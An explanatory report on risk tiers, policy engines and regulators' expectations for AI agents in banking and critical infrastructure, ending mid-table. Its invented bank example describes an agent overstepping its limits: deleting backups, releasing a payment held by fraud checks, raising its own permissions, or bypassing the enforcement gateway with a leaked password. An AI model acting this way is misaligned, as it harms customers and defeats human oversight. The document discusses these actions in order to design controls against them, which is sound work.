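# Risk tiers for AI agents and policy-as-code enforcement in regulated infrastructure

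## What agents do in regulated systems, and the basic terms

Organisations use risk tiers and policy-as-code together to control AI agents that act on live computer systems. They sort the actions an agent could take into tiers by how much harm each might do, then decide which the agent may carry out alone, which need a person's approval, and which only people may perform. Policy-as-code means writing those limits as rules that software can evaluate. A program between the agent and the live system applies them. Banks, utilities, hospitals and cloud operators use quite different versions of this method, partly because the terms are not yet standardised.

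### From a goal to a change in a live system

An AI agent uses a language model to pursue a goal by calling software tools as well as writing text. The model is the same kind of program used in a chatbot, which takes in text and produces more text. *Cloud Infrastructure Management in the Age of AI Agents* (Yang, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers turn such a model into an agent, chiefly by adding a reasoning loop, access to outside tools and some form of memory.

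The loop works like this. A surrounding program sends the model the goal, together with a list of tools and the arguments each one takes. The model replies with a tool call, which is a structured request to run one operation with given arguments. A request to release a payment might look like this:

```
{"tool": "release_payment",
 "arguments": {"payment_id": "HP-2291", "amount": 40000, "currency": "GBP"}}
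```

At this point the request is only text, and no money has moved. The surrounding program reads the request, runs the operation using whatever login the organisation has given the agent, and adds the result to the text the model works from. The result might be a confirmation, an error message or a page of log entries. The model then produces its next call. The cycle repeats, sometimes dozens of times, until the model returns a closing message instead of a call or the program reaches a limit and stops it.

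Yang and colleagues explain that every task on a cloud platform comes down to calls to the provider's programming interface. Some calls retrieve data, and others create, update or destroy resources, but a request to look something up can be nearly identical to a request to delete it. Other destructive requests look like routine edits. Changing a virtual machine (a rented computer that exists in software) from the "standard" type to the "spot" type looks like a change to one setting, but it requires destroying the machine and building another. Yang and colleagues gave this task to four prototype agents running on models of the GPT-4 generation, and three of them failed while trying to save an image of the old machine. Those failure rates are out of date, but the change still destroys the machine, whichever model requests it.

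### Why a wrong action differs from a wrong answer

Regulated infrastructure here means payments and banking, energy, health care and telecoms, along with the cloud systems they depend on. Public authorities supervise the operators, whose legal duties still apply when software does the work. UK financial firms reported in 2026 that three providers accounted for 79% of their cloud and computing relationships, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). A mistaken change at one provider can therefore affect many firms at once.

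A bank employee who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot can still notice the error, check the answer or ignore it. Nobody reviews an agent's tool call in this way unless someone deliberately adds that step. For this reason, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) keeps a model's output, an agent's decision and an agent's action separate, since each needs its own controls. *The Mills Review*, from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, describes companies now moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

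How bad a wrong action is depends heavily on its reversibility (whether anyone can undo it, and how difficult or expensive that would be) and its blast radius (how many people or systems it affects). Speed makes both worse. In Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025), Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, named the ability to do things "at pace" as the main source of new risk. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, argues that an agent can take an unexpected step while still pursuing its assigned goal, open a weakness that is hard to spot at the time, and then make it worse by continuing to work inside the bank's systems. This is an opinion article, not a measurement, but the mechanism follows directly from the agent's loop, in which each result feeds the next call.

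Agents at different banks can also create a combined risk that no single bank can see from its own logs, even if each agent follows its own firm's rules. In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports the Bank's warning that increasingly autonomous systems could amplify market volatility and pressure on liquidity (the ready availability of cash and buyers).

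### A fictional bank agent

Consider an invented example. A bank's operations team runs an agent that can perform four operations.

| Operation | What it changes | If it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Read the failed-payment log | Nothing in the payment system | The agent may draw a wrong conclusion or repeat customer data where it should not |
| Delete old backup copies | The copies disappear and disk space comes back | The bank may discover the loss only when it needs a copy |
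| Release a held payment of £40,000 | Money leaves for an account at another bank | Recovery depends on the recipient and the other bank |
| Change its own permissions | What the agent can do next | Limits on the other operations may stop working |

The team tells the agent to clear the overnight backlog of failed payments. According to the log, most of them failed because a server ran out of disk space. Deleting old backup copies would free some space. Once there is enough, the payments go through, except for one of £40,000 that the bank's checks have put on hold because the payee's name does not match the account. The agent has a tool that can release that payment, and another that can raise the limit on the agent's login if that limit blocks the release.

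Each step follows sensibly from the goal, and nobody has attacked the system or written a malicious instruction. The team wanted the backlog gone. It probably did not want the agent to sacrifice the backups, and it certainly did not want the agent to override the fraud checks, but the team had no reason to say so.

### Policy-as-code, the engine and the enforcement point

Policy-as-code is policy that an organisation writes in a formal language so that software can evaluate it. The organisation tests the policy and keeps it under version control, which records every change and who made it. The earliest precursor of policy-as-code is access control, the part of a computer system that determines which users may open, alter or run which resources. Access control works with identities and resources, so it can establish that a login belongs to the operations team and that the team may use the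 payment system.

The term "as code" comes from cloud computing. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* dates the movement to about a decade ago, when teams stopped configuring servers by hand and began describing the state they wanted in a file, a practice called infrastructure-as-code. A tool compares the file with what exists and issues the interface calls needed to make the two match. Because the file is text, other software can check it before anything is built. For example, a company can write a rule against databases open to the public internet and have a program reject any file that describes one. Open Policy Agent, a general-purpose program for evaluating such rules, and its rule language, Rego, are widely known tools for this.

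With agents, the same kind of check moves to the tool call. TechTarget describes Rego rules at the agent's tool-calling layer, where software evaluates each request before it runs. Unlike an infrastructure file, which is a finished plan that an engineer can read in full, a tool call is one step in a plan that may not exist yet, because the model will choose the next step after it receives the result of this one.

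Darapaneni and colleagues describe the shift as a move from access control to action control. They divide an agent's authority into the data it may reach, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. They say access control covers only the data, and action control has to cover the rest at the moment the agent acts. They present these terms as their own working vocabulary, not an established taxonomy, but the terms fit the invented bank well. There, access control determines whether the agent's login may reach the payment system, while action control determines whether the agent may release a particular payment, given its size and an outstanding name mismatch.

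Two components do the work. The policy engine is the program that evaluates a proposed action against the rules. It takes in the tool call, along with facts such as which agent sent it and whether the payment is on hold, and returns one of three outcomes:

- allow, and the call goes ahead;
- escalate, and the system holds the call and passes it to a person for decision;
- deny, and the call does not run.

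The enforcement point is where the system puts that outcome into effect. In the invented bank, it could be a gateway in front of the payment system that forwards the calls the engine allows and blocks the rest. Both terms predate AI agents. The US standards institute NIST used them in its 2020 guidance on zero trust, a security model in which a request is not trusted merely because it comes from inside the network.

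Keeping the two apart lets a bank change a rule in one place without rewriting every system it protects. But it also means that if the agent can bypass the gateway and reach the payment system directly, for example with a password left in a settings file, it can move money even when the engine returns "deny".

The engine usually operates with default deny and a decision log. Under default deny, the engine refuses any action that no rule permits, so a new tool stays unusable until someone writes a rule for it. The decision log records each proposed action, the version of the rule that applied, the outcome and any approver. Such logs can support legal record-keeping duties, but they don't show whether the rule the engine applied was a good one.

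People decide what the policy engine permits. TechTarget lists legal interpretation and business risk tolerance among the matters left to people. Before the agent starts work, someone has to decide how much freedom it should have for each action.

### Three tiers, by name

Tiers are the usual way to record what an agent may do with each action. In the autonomous tier, the agent may carry out the action alone, with a record kept. In the approval tier, the agent may prepare the action, but a named person must release it. In the human-only tier, the agent may advise on the action but never carry it out.

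Each action has its own tier, so one agent will normally have actions in several tiers. In the invented bank, reading the log seems to belong in the autonomous tier, and the £40,000 release is an obvious candidate for approval. Changing the agent's own permissions belongs with humans only, because permissions don't effectively limit an agent that can change them. Deleting old backups is harder to place because it is routine, which is a reason to let the agent do it, but also irreversible.

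The tiers roughly match the engine's outcomes. The engine will usually allow a call in the autonomous tier, escalate one in the approval tier and deny one in the human-only tier. It may still deny an autonomous-tier call if the arguments are wrong, for example if the agent requests another department's records when reading the log. Together, the tiers set the agent's allowed autonomy, which is how much the organisation permits it to do alone. This is different from what the agent is able to do, since the invented agent is able to perform all four operations from its first day.

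Many published schemes number their tiers, but Tier 1 is the strictest in one and Tier 3 in another. A bank that buys software built on one convention and writes its policy in the other could let an agent freely take actions the bank meant to forbid. Naming the tiers instead of numbering them avoids this problem.

### How far banks had let agents act by late 2026

Most financial firms in the best recent survey had agents, and very few let them act freely. The survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), which the Bank ran jointly with the FCA and published on 26 October. It drew responses from 196 firms, including insurers and investment firms as well as banks, and 105 of them completed the full version with detailed questions about agents. Of those, DIGIT reports, 80% had deployed agents. The firms could report more than one kind of use:

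| Use of agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support for human decisions | 80% |
| Executing actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Broad autonomy, with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

No more than 9% of the surveyed firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting plans for the following year. The invented agent with its £40,000 payment would therefore be unusual. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report on the survey, notes that the sample is small and that the firms described themselves.

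Other surveys report much higher figures. CIO Dive cites a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave the agents autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, against the regulators' 2%. Most of the gap probably comes from differing definitions of "autonomy". If the term includes acting within fixed rules or with approval for some steps, the UK figure is between 46% and 70%, depending on how far the categories overlap, and the two surveys no longer conflict. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) similarly advise caution about adoption claims because the industry has no clear definition. Adoption figures can also include pilots. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) puts adoption of agentic AI at 52% of financial firms worldwide,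 but more than half of those were still running pilots, and the share among traditional institutions was 45%.

Banks differ in what they let agents do. BNY, a large US bank, had over 100 "digital employees" in October 2025, whose jobs included payment remediation, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). One of them, Payment Pete, has a login and a human manager responsible for its quality control, according to the chief executive's remarks in Cyprus Mail's *Major banks accelerate adoption of autonomous agentic AI* (2026). At the Swiss bank UBS, agents can trade and complete money transfers once a financial adviser has made the decision with the client. Morgan Stanley rules out autonomous decisions on portfolios, and 凤凰网 lists JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs among the firms that do not let AI decide trades.

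Banks are more wary of third-party agents than of their own, which at least carry a login the bank issued. Daly (2026) reports in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* that by October 2026 JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley had restricted or blocked such agents because the banks struggle to tell whether a customer has authorised an agent's actions.

Written AI policies are more common than checks on AI systems. In the UK survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their systems, and about as many reported periodic reviews.

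## What regulators require when an agent acts

Financial regulators mostly apply existing duties to AI agents instead of writing new law. Those duties fall on the firm, because an agent cannot hold a licence or pay a fine. Countries differ in how closely they specify which actions need human involvement, and in how much legal force their requirements have. Regulators can enforce binding rules with penalties. Guidance explains how the regulator reads those rules or what it regards as good practice, and a firm can usually depart from it for a good reason.

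### Britain: the firm and its managers answer for the agent

The main British text is the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which the regulator published on 24 November for regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether the firm built the system or bought it. The FCA expects a firm to show that it understands how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and what controls would manage those risks in real time and under stress. A monthly review of the decision log probably wouldn't be enough on its own, because a payment could go out weeks before anyone reviewed it. A policy engine that checks each tool call before it runs is one real-time control.

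The statement explains existing rules and adds no new ones. The FCA has long held that it will not introduce AI-specific regulation, according to a Latham & Watkins analysis relayed in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026). The legal force comes from older rules. The Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to retail customers, give them the information they need and support their financial objectives. A separate regime makes senior managers personally accountable for their part of the business, including the models in their area, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*.

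Firms had complained that they could not tell how these general duties applied to AI, and a parliamentary committee had recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026. The FCA responded with *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of examples of good and poor practice published on 19 October. It drew the examples from its supervision of firms, contacts with industry and AI testing programmes. They cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep working through disruption). Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision to follow, and advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. The examples aren't directly binding, but a bank that did something the FCA had already listed as poor practice would find it hard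 to argue that the resulting harm was unforeseeable.

Companies that supply agents to the public may need the FCA's permission for what those agents do. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) quotes the regulator's warning that agents could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". An agent that only provides information may need no authorisation. Once it moves money, arranges borrowing or makes investment decisions, the company behind it has to work out which of those activities need permission, and it cannot avoid this by describing itself as a technology provider. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that a product can come within the rules later, as its maker extends what it does. For example, adding a payment tool to an app that previously only showed balances could change its maker's legal position.

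Banks also have to prepare for agents that belong to their customers. According to Albu, the FCA wants them to work out how to recognise an agent, what consents are in place, what the agent may do, and how the customer gets help if something goes wrong. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept an agent's payment instruction at all. Business Quarter reports that the FCA's guidance for consumers describes several ways to delegate authority, including approving each transaction and letting the agent work within preset limits. Those two are much the same as the approval and autonomous tiers, except that the customer sets them instead of the bank. On 30 November, O'Hanlon (2026) reported the regulator's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*.

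### Thailand and Singapore: actions that need a person

The Bank of Thailand, the country's central bank and banking supervisor, comes closest to listing actions that an agent may not take alone. According to *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026), the bank's September 2025 policy requires human participation or oversight whenever a firm uses AI for "strategic functions", which include approving credit, account openings, deposits, withdrawals and transfers.

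Accounts of the policy disagree about whether it is binding. Kang writes "required", while the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Thailand Issues New AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2025) calls the document voluntary. Mondaq's *Thailand issues AI risk management guidelines for financial service providers* calls the text guidelines but says firms "must" embed human oversight in decisions. Most likely, the policy sets firm conditions for anyone who follows it but carries no penalty of its own. Kang read the policy to test a framework for AI-written software against it, and neither the Bank of Thailand nor any regulated firm has validated that reading. Even so, a Thai bank would be unwise to treat the list as optional, because the Bank of Thailand both wrote it and supervises the bank.

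The list requires a person to be involved in approving a transfer but does not specify how closely. According to Mondaq, the degree of human oversight depends on the level of risk and impact. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Drafts AI Risk Management Guidelines For Financial Service Providers* (2025) reports that the June 2025 draft named agentic AI in its definition of an AI system and left out rule-based automation, such as software that matches conditions. Under that definition, an agent counts as AI, but a policy engine that applies fixed rules to the agent does not.

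Singapore has the most detailed official text written specifically for agents. Its telecoms and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched a voluntary framework for organisations in any sector in January 2026, and released version 1.5 on 20 May after more than 60 companies had commented on the first. In IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the risk of an agent's actions depends on factors such as their scope, their reversibility and the agent's level of autonomy. Scope covers whether the agent can change data or only read it, and how many different actions its tools allow. IMDA notes that some changes are hard to undo because they create obligations to other people, as when an agent enters into a contract.

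IMDA recommends that organisations define checkpoints where a person must approve the agent's next step. It suggests four kinds:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or doing something that may create legal liability;
- irreversible actions, with permanent deletion of data, outgoing messages and payments as examples;
- unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its area of work;
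- limits that users set for themselves, such as approval for purchases above a chosen amount.

IMDA's examples are specific enough to write rules from, but they support different rules for payments. IMDA lists payments, without qualification, among irreversible actions. Elsewhere, it describes an agent that needs approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a predefined amount. The framework is voluntary and offers both options, so a bank that adopts it still has to choose between them.

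IMDA is firmer about how to apply limits. It prefers access controls that block an agent from calling a tool over written instructions not to call it. It also gives a rule of thumb that nobody should be able to grant an agent greater permissions than they hold. Under that rule, a junior employee at the invented bank who cannot release held payments cannot authorise the agent to release them either.

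### The United States: agents outside the main guidance

American bank regulators issue guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. A model here is a quantitative method that turns data into estimates, such as a credit score. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), usually cited as SR 26-2. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The definition of a model also excludes deterministic software that applies rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it would normally exclude a policy engine.

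Oddly, the guidance therefore covers a statistical fraud score that puts a payment on hold but not an agent that releases the payment.

The footnote that makes this exclusion also directs banks to use their own risk management to decide on controls for anything the guidance omits. Even for the models it covers, the guidance is not enforceable, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But they can act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. If a bank's agent repeatedly released fraudulent payments, the exclusion would probably not protect the bank from the wider law on safe banking.

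Other American texts had started to fill the gap by late 2026. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. A separate OCC framework (2026) tells examiners how to evaluate banks' use of what it terms "Super Intelligence", including agents, in areas such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. It covers permitted uses, human approval and human monitoring, and it includes risk tiers for agents that the OCC labels illustrative. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the state supervisors' umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers in September, and that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. An examiner may therefore ask a bank how it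 sorts its agents by risk, even though SR 26-2 does not require it to sort them.

### Critical infrastructure: the EU AI Act and the North American grid

The European Union's AI Act is binding law and reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, consider it the closest thing to a binding text in this field, but object that its scope does not account for agents because lawmakers finished it before agents were common. That is fair as a comment on the drafting, since the Act never mentions AI agents. But an agent that calls tools fits the Act's definition of an AI system, which includes software that operates with some autonomy and produces outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments.

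The high-risk list includes AI used as a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The term "safety component" narrows this category considerably. Examples in the Act's preamble include systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres. An agent that adjusts protective equipment at a water utility could easily qualify, while one that drafts the utility's maintenance schedule probably would not. Banking isn't in this category. AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness is high-risk under another heading, which exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The agent with the £40,000 payment would almost certainly fall outside the high-risk rules, even at a bank in Frankfurt.

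Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. These rules do not require a person to approve each action. The article sets a more exact rule only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

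The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the duties for this high-risk list were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. An operator should therefore take its deadline from the current consolidated law, not the 2024 text.

Electricity companies in North America already work under binding rules that affect agents, although the rules were not written for agents. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes cybersecurity standards for the high-voltage grid, and in the United States federal regulators approve and enforce them, with fines that can exceed $1 million per violation per day. Grid companies sort their computer systems into high, medium and low impact, according to how badly a failure could affect the grid. For high-impact and medium-impact systems, the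 standard CIP-010 requires them to keep a record of the approved configuration, including the operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. They must authorise and document any change that departs from this record, and work out beforehand which security controls the change could affect.

Under the NERC standard CIP-010, an agent that installs a patch in a grid control centre needs an authorised change, just as an engineer does. The standard doesn't specify who must authorise the change, or rule out software doing so. It covers changes to the computers but not the commands they send, so it doesn't apply when an agent opens a circuit breaker without altering any software. Other NERC standards govern the people who operate the grid, and one requires companies to staff real-time control positions with certified operators.

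### Which duties can become rules

Some of these duties specify an action that a policy engine can detect from a tool call. Others set a standard, such as "foreseeable harm" or "commensurate with the risks", which someone must interpret before anyone can write a rule.

| Text | Legal force | Names agents? | What it specifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA statement, November 2026 | Guidance on binding duties | Yes | A standard: understand autonomy, risks and real-time controls |
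| Bank of Thailand policy, September 2025 | Accounts differ | Yes, in the draft | Named actions, including approval of transfers; degree of oversight depends on risk |
| Singapore framework, version 1.5 | Voluntary | Yes | Example actions, including payments and permanent deletion |
| US guidance SR 26-2 | Not enforceable | Only to exclude them | Nothing specific to agents |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Binding for high-risk systems | No | Mostly a standard; a two-person check for biometric matches |
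| NERC standard CIP-010 | Binding | No | A named action: changing an approved configuration |

Kang observes that institutions can calibrate oversight precisely where a regulator has clearly defined the functions that need it. In the example of the £40,000 payment, if the invented bank were in Bangkok, its team could start from the Thai list and write a rule that escalates every call to `release_payment`. The engine would check only the tool name in the call, not the amount or the mismatched payee name.

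The rule's phrase "human participation or human oversight" might mean that a person must release the payment, or only that someone watches the agent and can step in. The approval tier satisfies the stricter reading, so it is the safer choice. How the rule applies to the rest of the backlog is less clear, because those payments go through once the agent frees some disk space, without a call to `release_payment`. If the bank had approved them before the server failed, the agent approves nothing new by clearing the fault. The team needs to decide whether to accept that reading before it writes its own rule, or a person may end up approving hundreds of routine payments. Under the Singapore framework, the team would also have to consider how the agent frees the space, because IMDA's examples of actions that may need approval include permanently deleting old backups.

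If the payment belongs to a retail customer, the London team starts from the Consumer Duty. A policy engine can't look up whether a harm is foreseeable, so the team has to choose facts that stand in for foreseeability. It might escalate any payment over £50,000, a threshold many people would call proportionate, but that rule would let this payment through. Or it might escalate any payment whose payee name doesn't match the account, which would stop this one. The second rule is much easier to defend here, because the bank's own checks had already flagged the problem. But the Duty doesn't specify which rule to use, and the FCA might only examine the team's choice after a customer had lost money. A harder question is whether code can capture a standard like this at all.

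The Thai list doesn't mention the agent's fourth operation, changing its own permissions, because that isn't a credit decision, an account opening or a transfer. The FCA's standard does cover it, because a bank that let an agent raise its own payment limit could hardly show that it understood how much autonomy the agent had.

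## Levels of autonomy, and the difference between ability and permission

A bank that has to show its agent's level of autonomy needs a way to describe it. Engineers have graded the autonomy of machines since the 1970s, and most proposals for AI agents borrow from those scales. The scales measure different things, though, and a bank can easily mistake a statement about what an agent can do for a decision about what it is allowed to do.

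### From underwater vehicles to user roles

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Its ten-level scale describes how a person and a computer share a decision. Near the bottom, the computer only suggests options. In the middle, it picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At the top, it decides both whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

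The best-known scale is the one for cars. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), based on who drives and who takes over when the system can't continue. At Level 3, the system drives but relies on a person to respond when it requests help. At Level 4, it must handle the situation even if nobody responds, according to Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*. The level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, so one car can operate at several levels during a trip. It also depends on the role the design gives the driver, not on how well the driver performs it, so someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver.

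For AI agents, the most widely reused scale comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. It measures the role left to the user:

- an operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help;
- a collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point;
- a consultant gives advice and preferences while the agent leads;
- an approver steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or reaches a consequential action;
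- an observer can read the logs and press an emergency off switch, but has no other control.

Feng and colleagues describe one research agent in all five roles, with the same model, tools and request. They use this example to argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while an agent that can only use a calculator may run all day without supervision.

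Their proposed test for autonomy blurs this distinction somewhat. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds more user involvement in each round until the agent's success rate passes a threshold. The amount of help the agent needed determines its level. But an agent may need help because it can't do the task or because its designers made it wait for approval, and the test can give both the same level.

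### ExxonMobil's two scales

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues use one scale for capability, from C1 to C5, and another for allowed autonomy, from A1 to A5. They work at the oil company ExxonMobil and designed the framework to fit the company's existing reviews of AI projects.

| Level | Capability (C): what the system can do | Allowed autonomy (A): what it may do |
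|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called, as a pattern-recognition model does | Perform one bounded task when a person invokes it ("hands on") |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise, as in predictive maintenance | Recommend, while people carry out every action ("instructions on") |
| 3 | Plan and call tools to finish a task that a person has defined | Carry out a workflow under supervision ("eyes on") |
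| 4 | Break an open-ended goal into steps and coordinate many tools | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, with nobody approving each step ("mind on") |
| 5 | Run, monitor and adapt an entire operation | Make decisions under policies that people authorised beforehand ("mind off") |

The review team assesses capability first, and the result sets a ceiling. A C3 system can have an allowed level of A3 at most. The team then considers whether the risk at that level is acceptable. If it isn't, the team lowers the allowed level by one and considers the risk again. For a system with capability level *c*, the procedure therefore finds the highest allowed level *a* that meets two conditions:

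```
a* = max { a ≤ c : the risk at level a is acceptable }
```

If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system before the company deploys it. Zheng and colleagues expect this to be rare, because people keep full control at A1. What counts as acceptable depends on a risk questionnaire that is separate from the levels.

One of the systems Zheng and colleagues describe repairs data gaps in a platform that handles live readings from drilling sensors. When a user tells it to find and fix data gaps, a supervising agent calls one agent to locate the gaps, another to diagnose the cause from job logs, and a third to start a job that fills the missing data. Each of these agents is at C3 on its own, but Zheng and colleagues rate the whole system C4 because together the agents can turn a broad goal into a chain of repairs.

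ExxonMobil deployed it at A3. A person monitors the results, approves consequential actions and can intervene. The company ruled out A4 because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data pipelines, introduce unnoticed errors or waste a lot of computing power. Zheng and colleagues also justify A3 partly by saying that the repairs are reversible. The two claims are consistent only if someone notices a bad repair before other systems use the data.

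A second system helps engineers interpret about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It is capable of C3, but the company allows it only A2, so it may advise but not act. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and a sizing mistake is very hard to undo once the equipment is down a well. The two cases show reviewers using the framework, but Zheng and colleagues leave measured results to later work.

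Reversibility matters most at A3, where every action needs human approval, a way to return to the previous step, or some other way to limit the damage. Zheng and colleagues contrast an agent that commits changes to a code repository with one that generates and executes control commands for a chemical process. Engineers can restore the earlier code but not chemicals that have already reacted. The two agents might use the same model and be equally capable, but only the coding agent could qualify for A3 on reversibility alone.

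### When a middle tier is riskier than a higher one

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft from September, uses a different scale. It defines each tier partly by who or what takes over when the agent can't continue. Hsu, the first author, is a former acting head of the OCC.

| Tier | What the agent does | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests; a person does the work | None needed |
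| T1 | Performs single actions, each at a person's request | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a task in several steps; a person approves every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task within limits, and requests help when uncertain or at set triggers | The person, after a handoff |
| T4 | Works within limits without approval at the time; software blocks everything else | The system, by moving to a tested safe state |
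| U (unprofiled) | Unknown, because nobody has specified its limits or fallback | Undefined |

A loan agent that pauses before every change to a bank's records is at T2. A system that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds, under preset rules, is at T4. U is a finding that something is missing, not a degree of autonomy. A bank with an agent in U has to fix the gaps, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

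The tier is one part of a larger claim about a deployment *D*:

```
S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)
```

Here *T* is the tier, *O* is the setting in which the agent works (including its customers and jurisdiction), *A⁺* and *A⁻* are the kinds of action the bank permits and prohibits, and *C* is the controls around the agent. A vendor can't sell a bank "a T4 agent", because the tier depends partly on the bank's own settings.

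The behaviour of the bank's staff also affects an agent's tier. If the approval log shows people accepting everything by reflex, an agent set up as T2 counts as T3. Hsu and colleagues depart here from the SAE approach, under which an inattentive driver keeps the role of driver.

Hsu and colleagues argue that a T4 agent with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 agent whose human fallback is unreliable. They cite automation research, including studies of drivers who have to take back control, which found that people supervising a competent system become slow and disengaged. This research on other kinds of automation supports the mechanism but doesn't establish how often it would affect people supervising bank agents.

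In the invented bank, a T3 agent might pass the £40,000 payment to an operator at three in the morning. The operator has already approved hundreds of harmless releases that week, and approves this one too. At T4, software would block the release because of the name mismatch, leave the payment on hold and notify the operator. The customer might have to wait until morning, but the money would still be at the bank. This works because a payment can be put on hold fairly safely, whereas a chemical plant may have no safe way to stop halfway through a reaction.

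By this argument, moving an agent from A4 to A3 under ExxonMobil's procedure reduces the risk only if the supervisor is likely to catch errors. A team that assumes any human involvement makes the agent safer could mistakenly approve A3 without checking whether the supervisor is likely to catch them.

### Why tiers belong to actions

A single level doesn't work well for the invented agent, which both reads logs and releases payments. At A2, it could only advise, so staff would have to clear the backlog themselves. At A4, it could clear the backlog overnight, but it could also release the £40,000 payment. A3 allows some actions with approval and others without it, so a policy engine that received only "A3" couldn't choose between allow and escalate.

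Reavis (2026), who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, similarly notes in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI* that the same level of autonomy carries very different risks for easily reversible actions than for financial transactions. He leaves open whether one system should have several levels, partly because that could make a framework unwieldy. SAE's rule for cars is a useful precedent because it assigns levels to features. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, use Feng's roles as one input to a risk tier for the whole agent.

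Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, explain that an action's effects need to be treated separately from its approval because who authorised an action doesn't affect whether it can be reversed. A manager's approval, for example, doesn't make a payment easier to recover. They also treat a mandatory pause for review as a change in autonomy at that step only, so an agent can work alone for nine steps and need approval for the tenth.

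Safin and Balta consider two kinds of agent workable under strict rules. One monitors new legislation by itself but can only read outside sources. The other can make powerful, often irreversible changes, but a person triggers each one. Hsu and colleagues likewise consider a fully autonomous read-only agent less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval, at least judging by the type of action alone. Access to sensitive data can make the read-only agent considerably riskier.

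Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, ordered mainly by reversibility. They label these A1 to A12, which have nothing to do with ExxonMobil's A1 to A5. Three of the invented agent's operations fit the classes easily:

| Operation | Class in Hsu and colleagues | Reversibility they assign | Likely tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the failed-payment log | Read or retrieve | Not applicable | Autonomous |
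| Release the held payment | Move funds | Irreversible | Approval |
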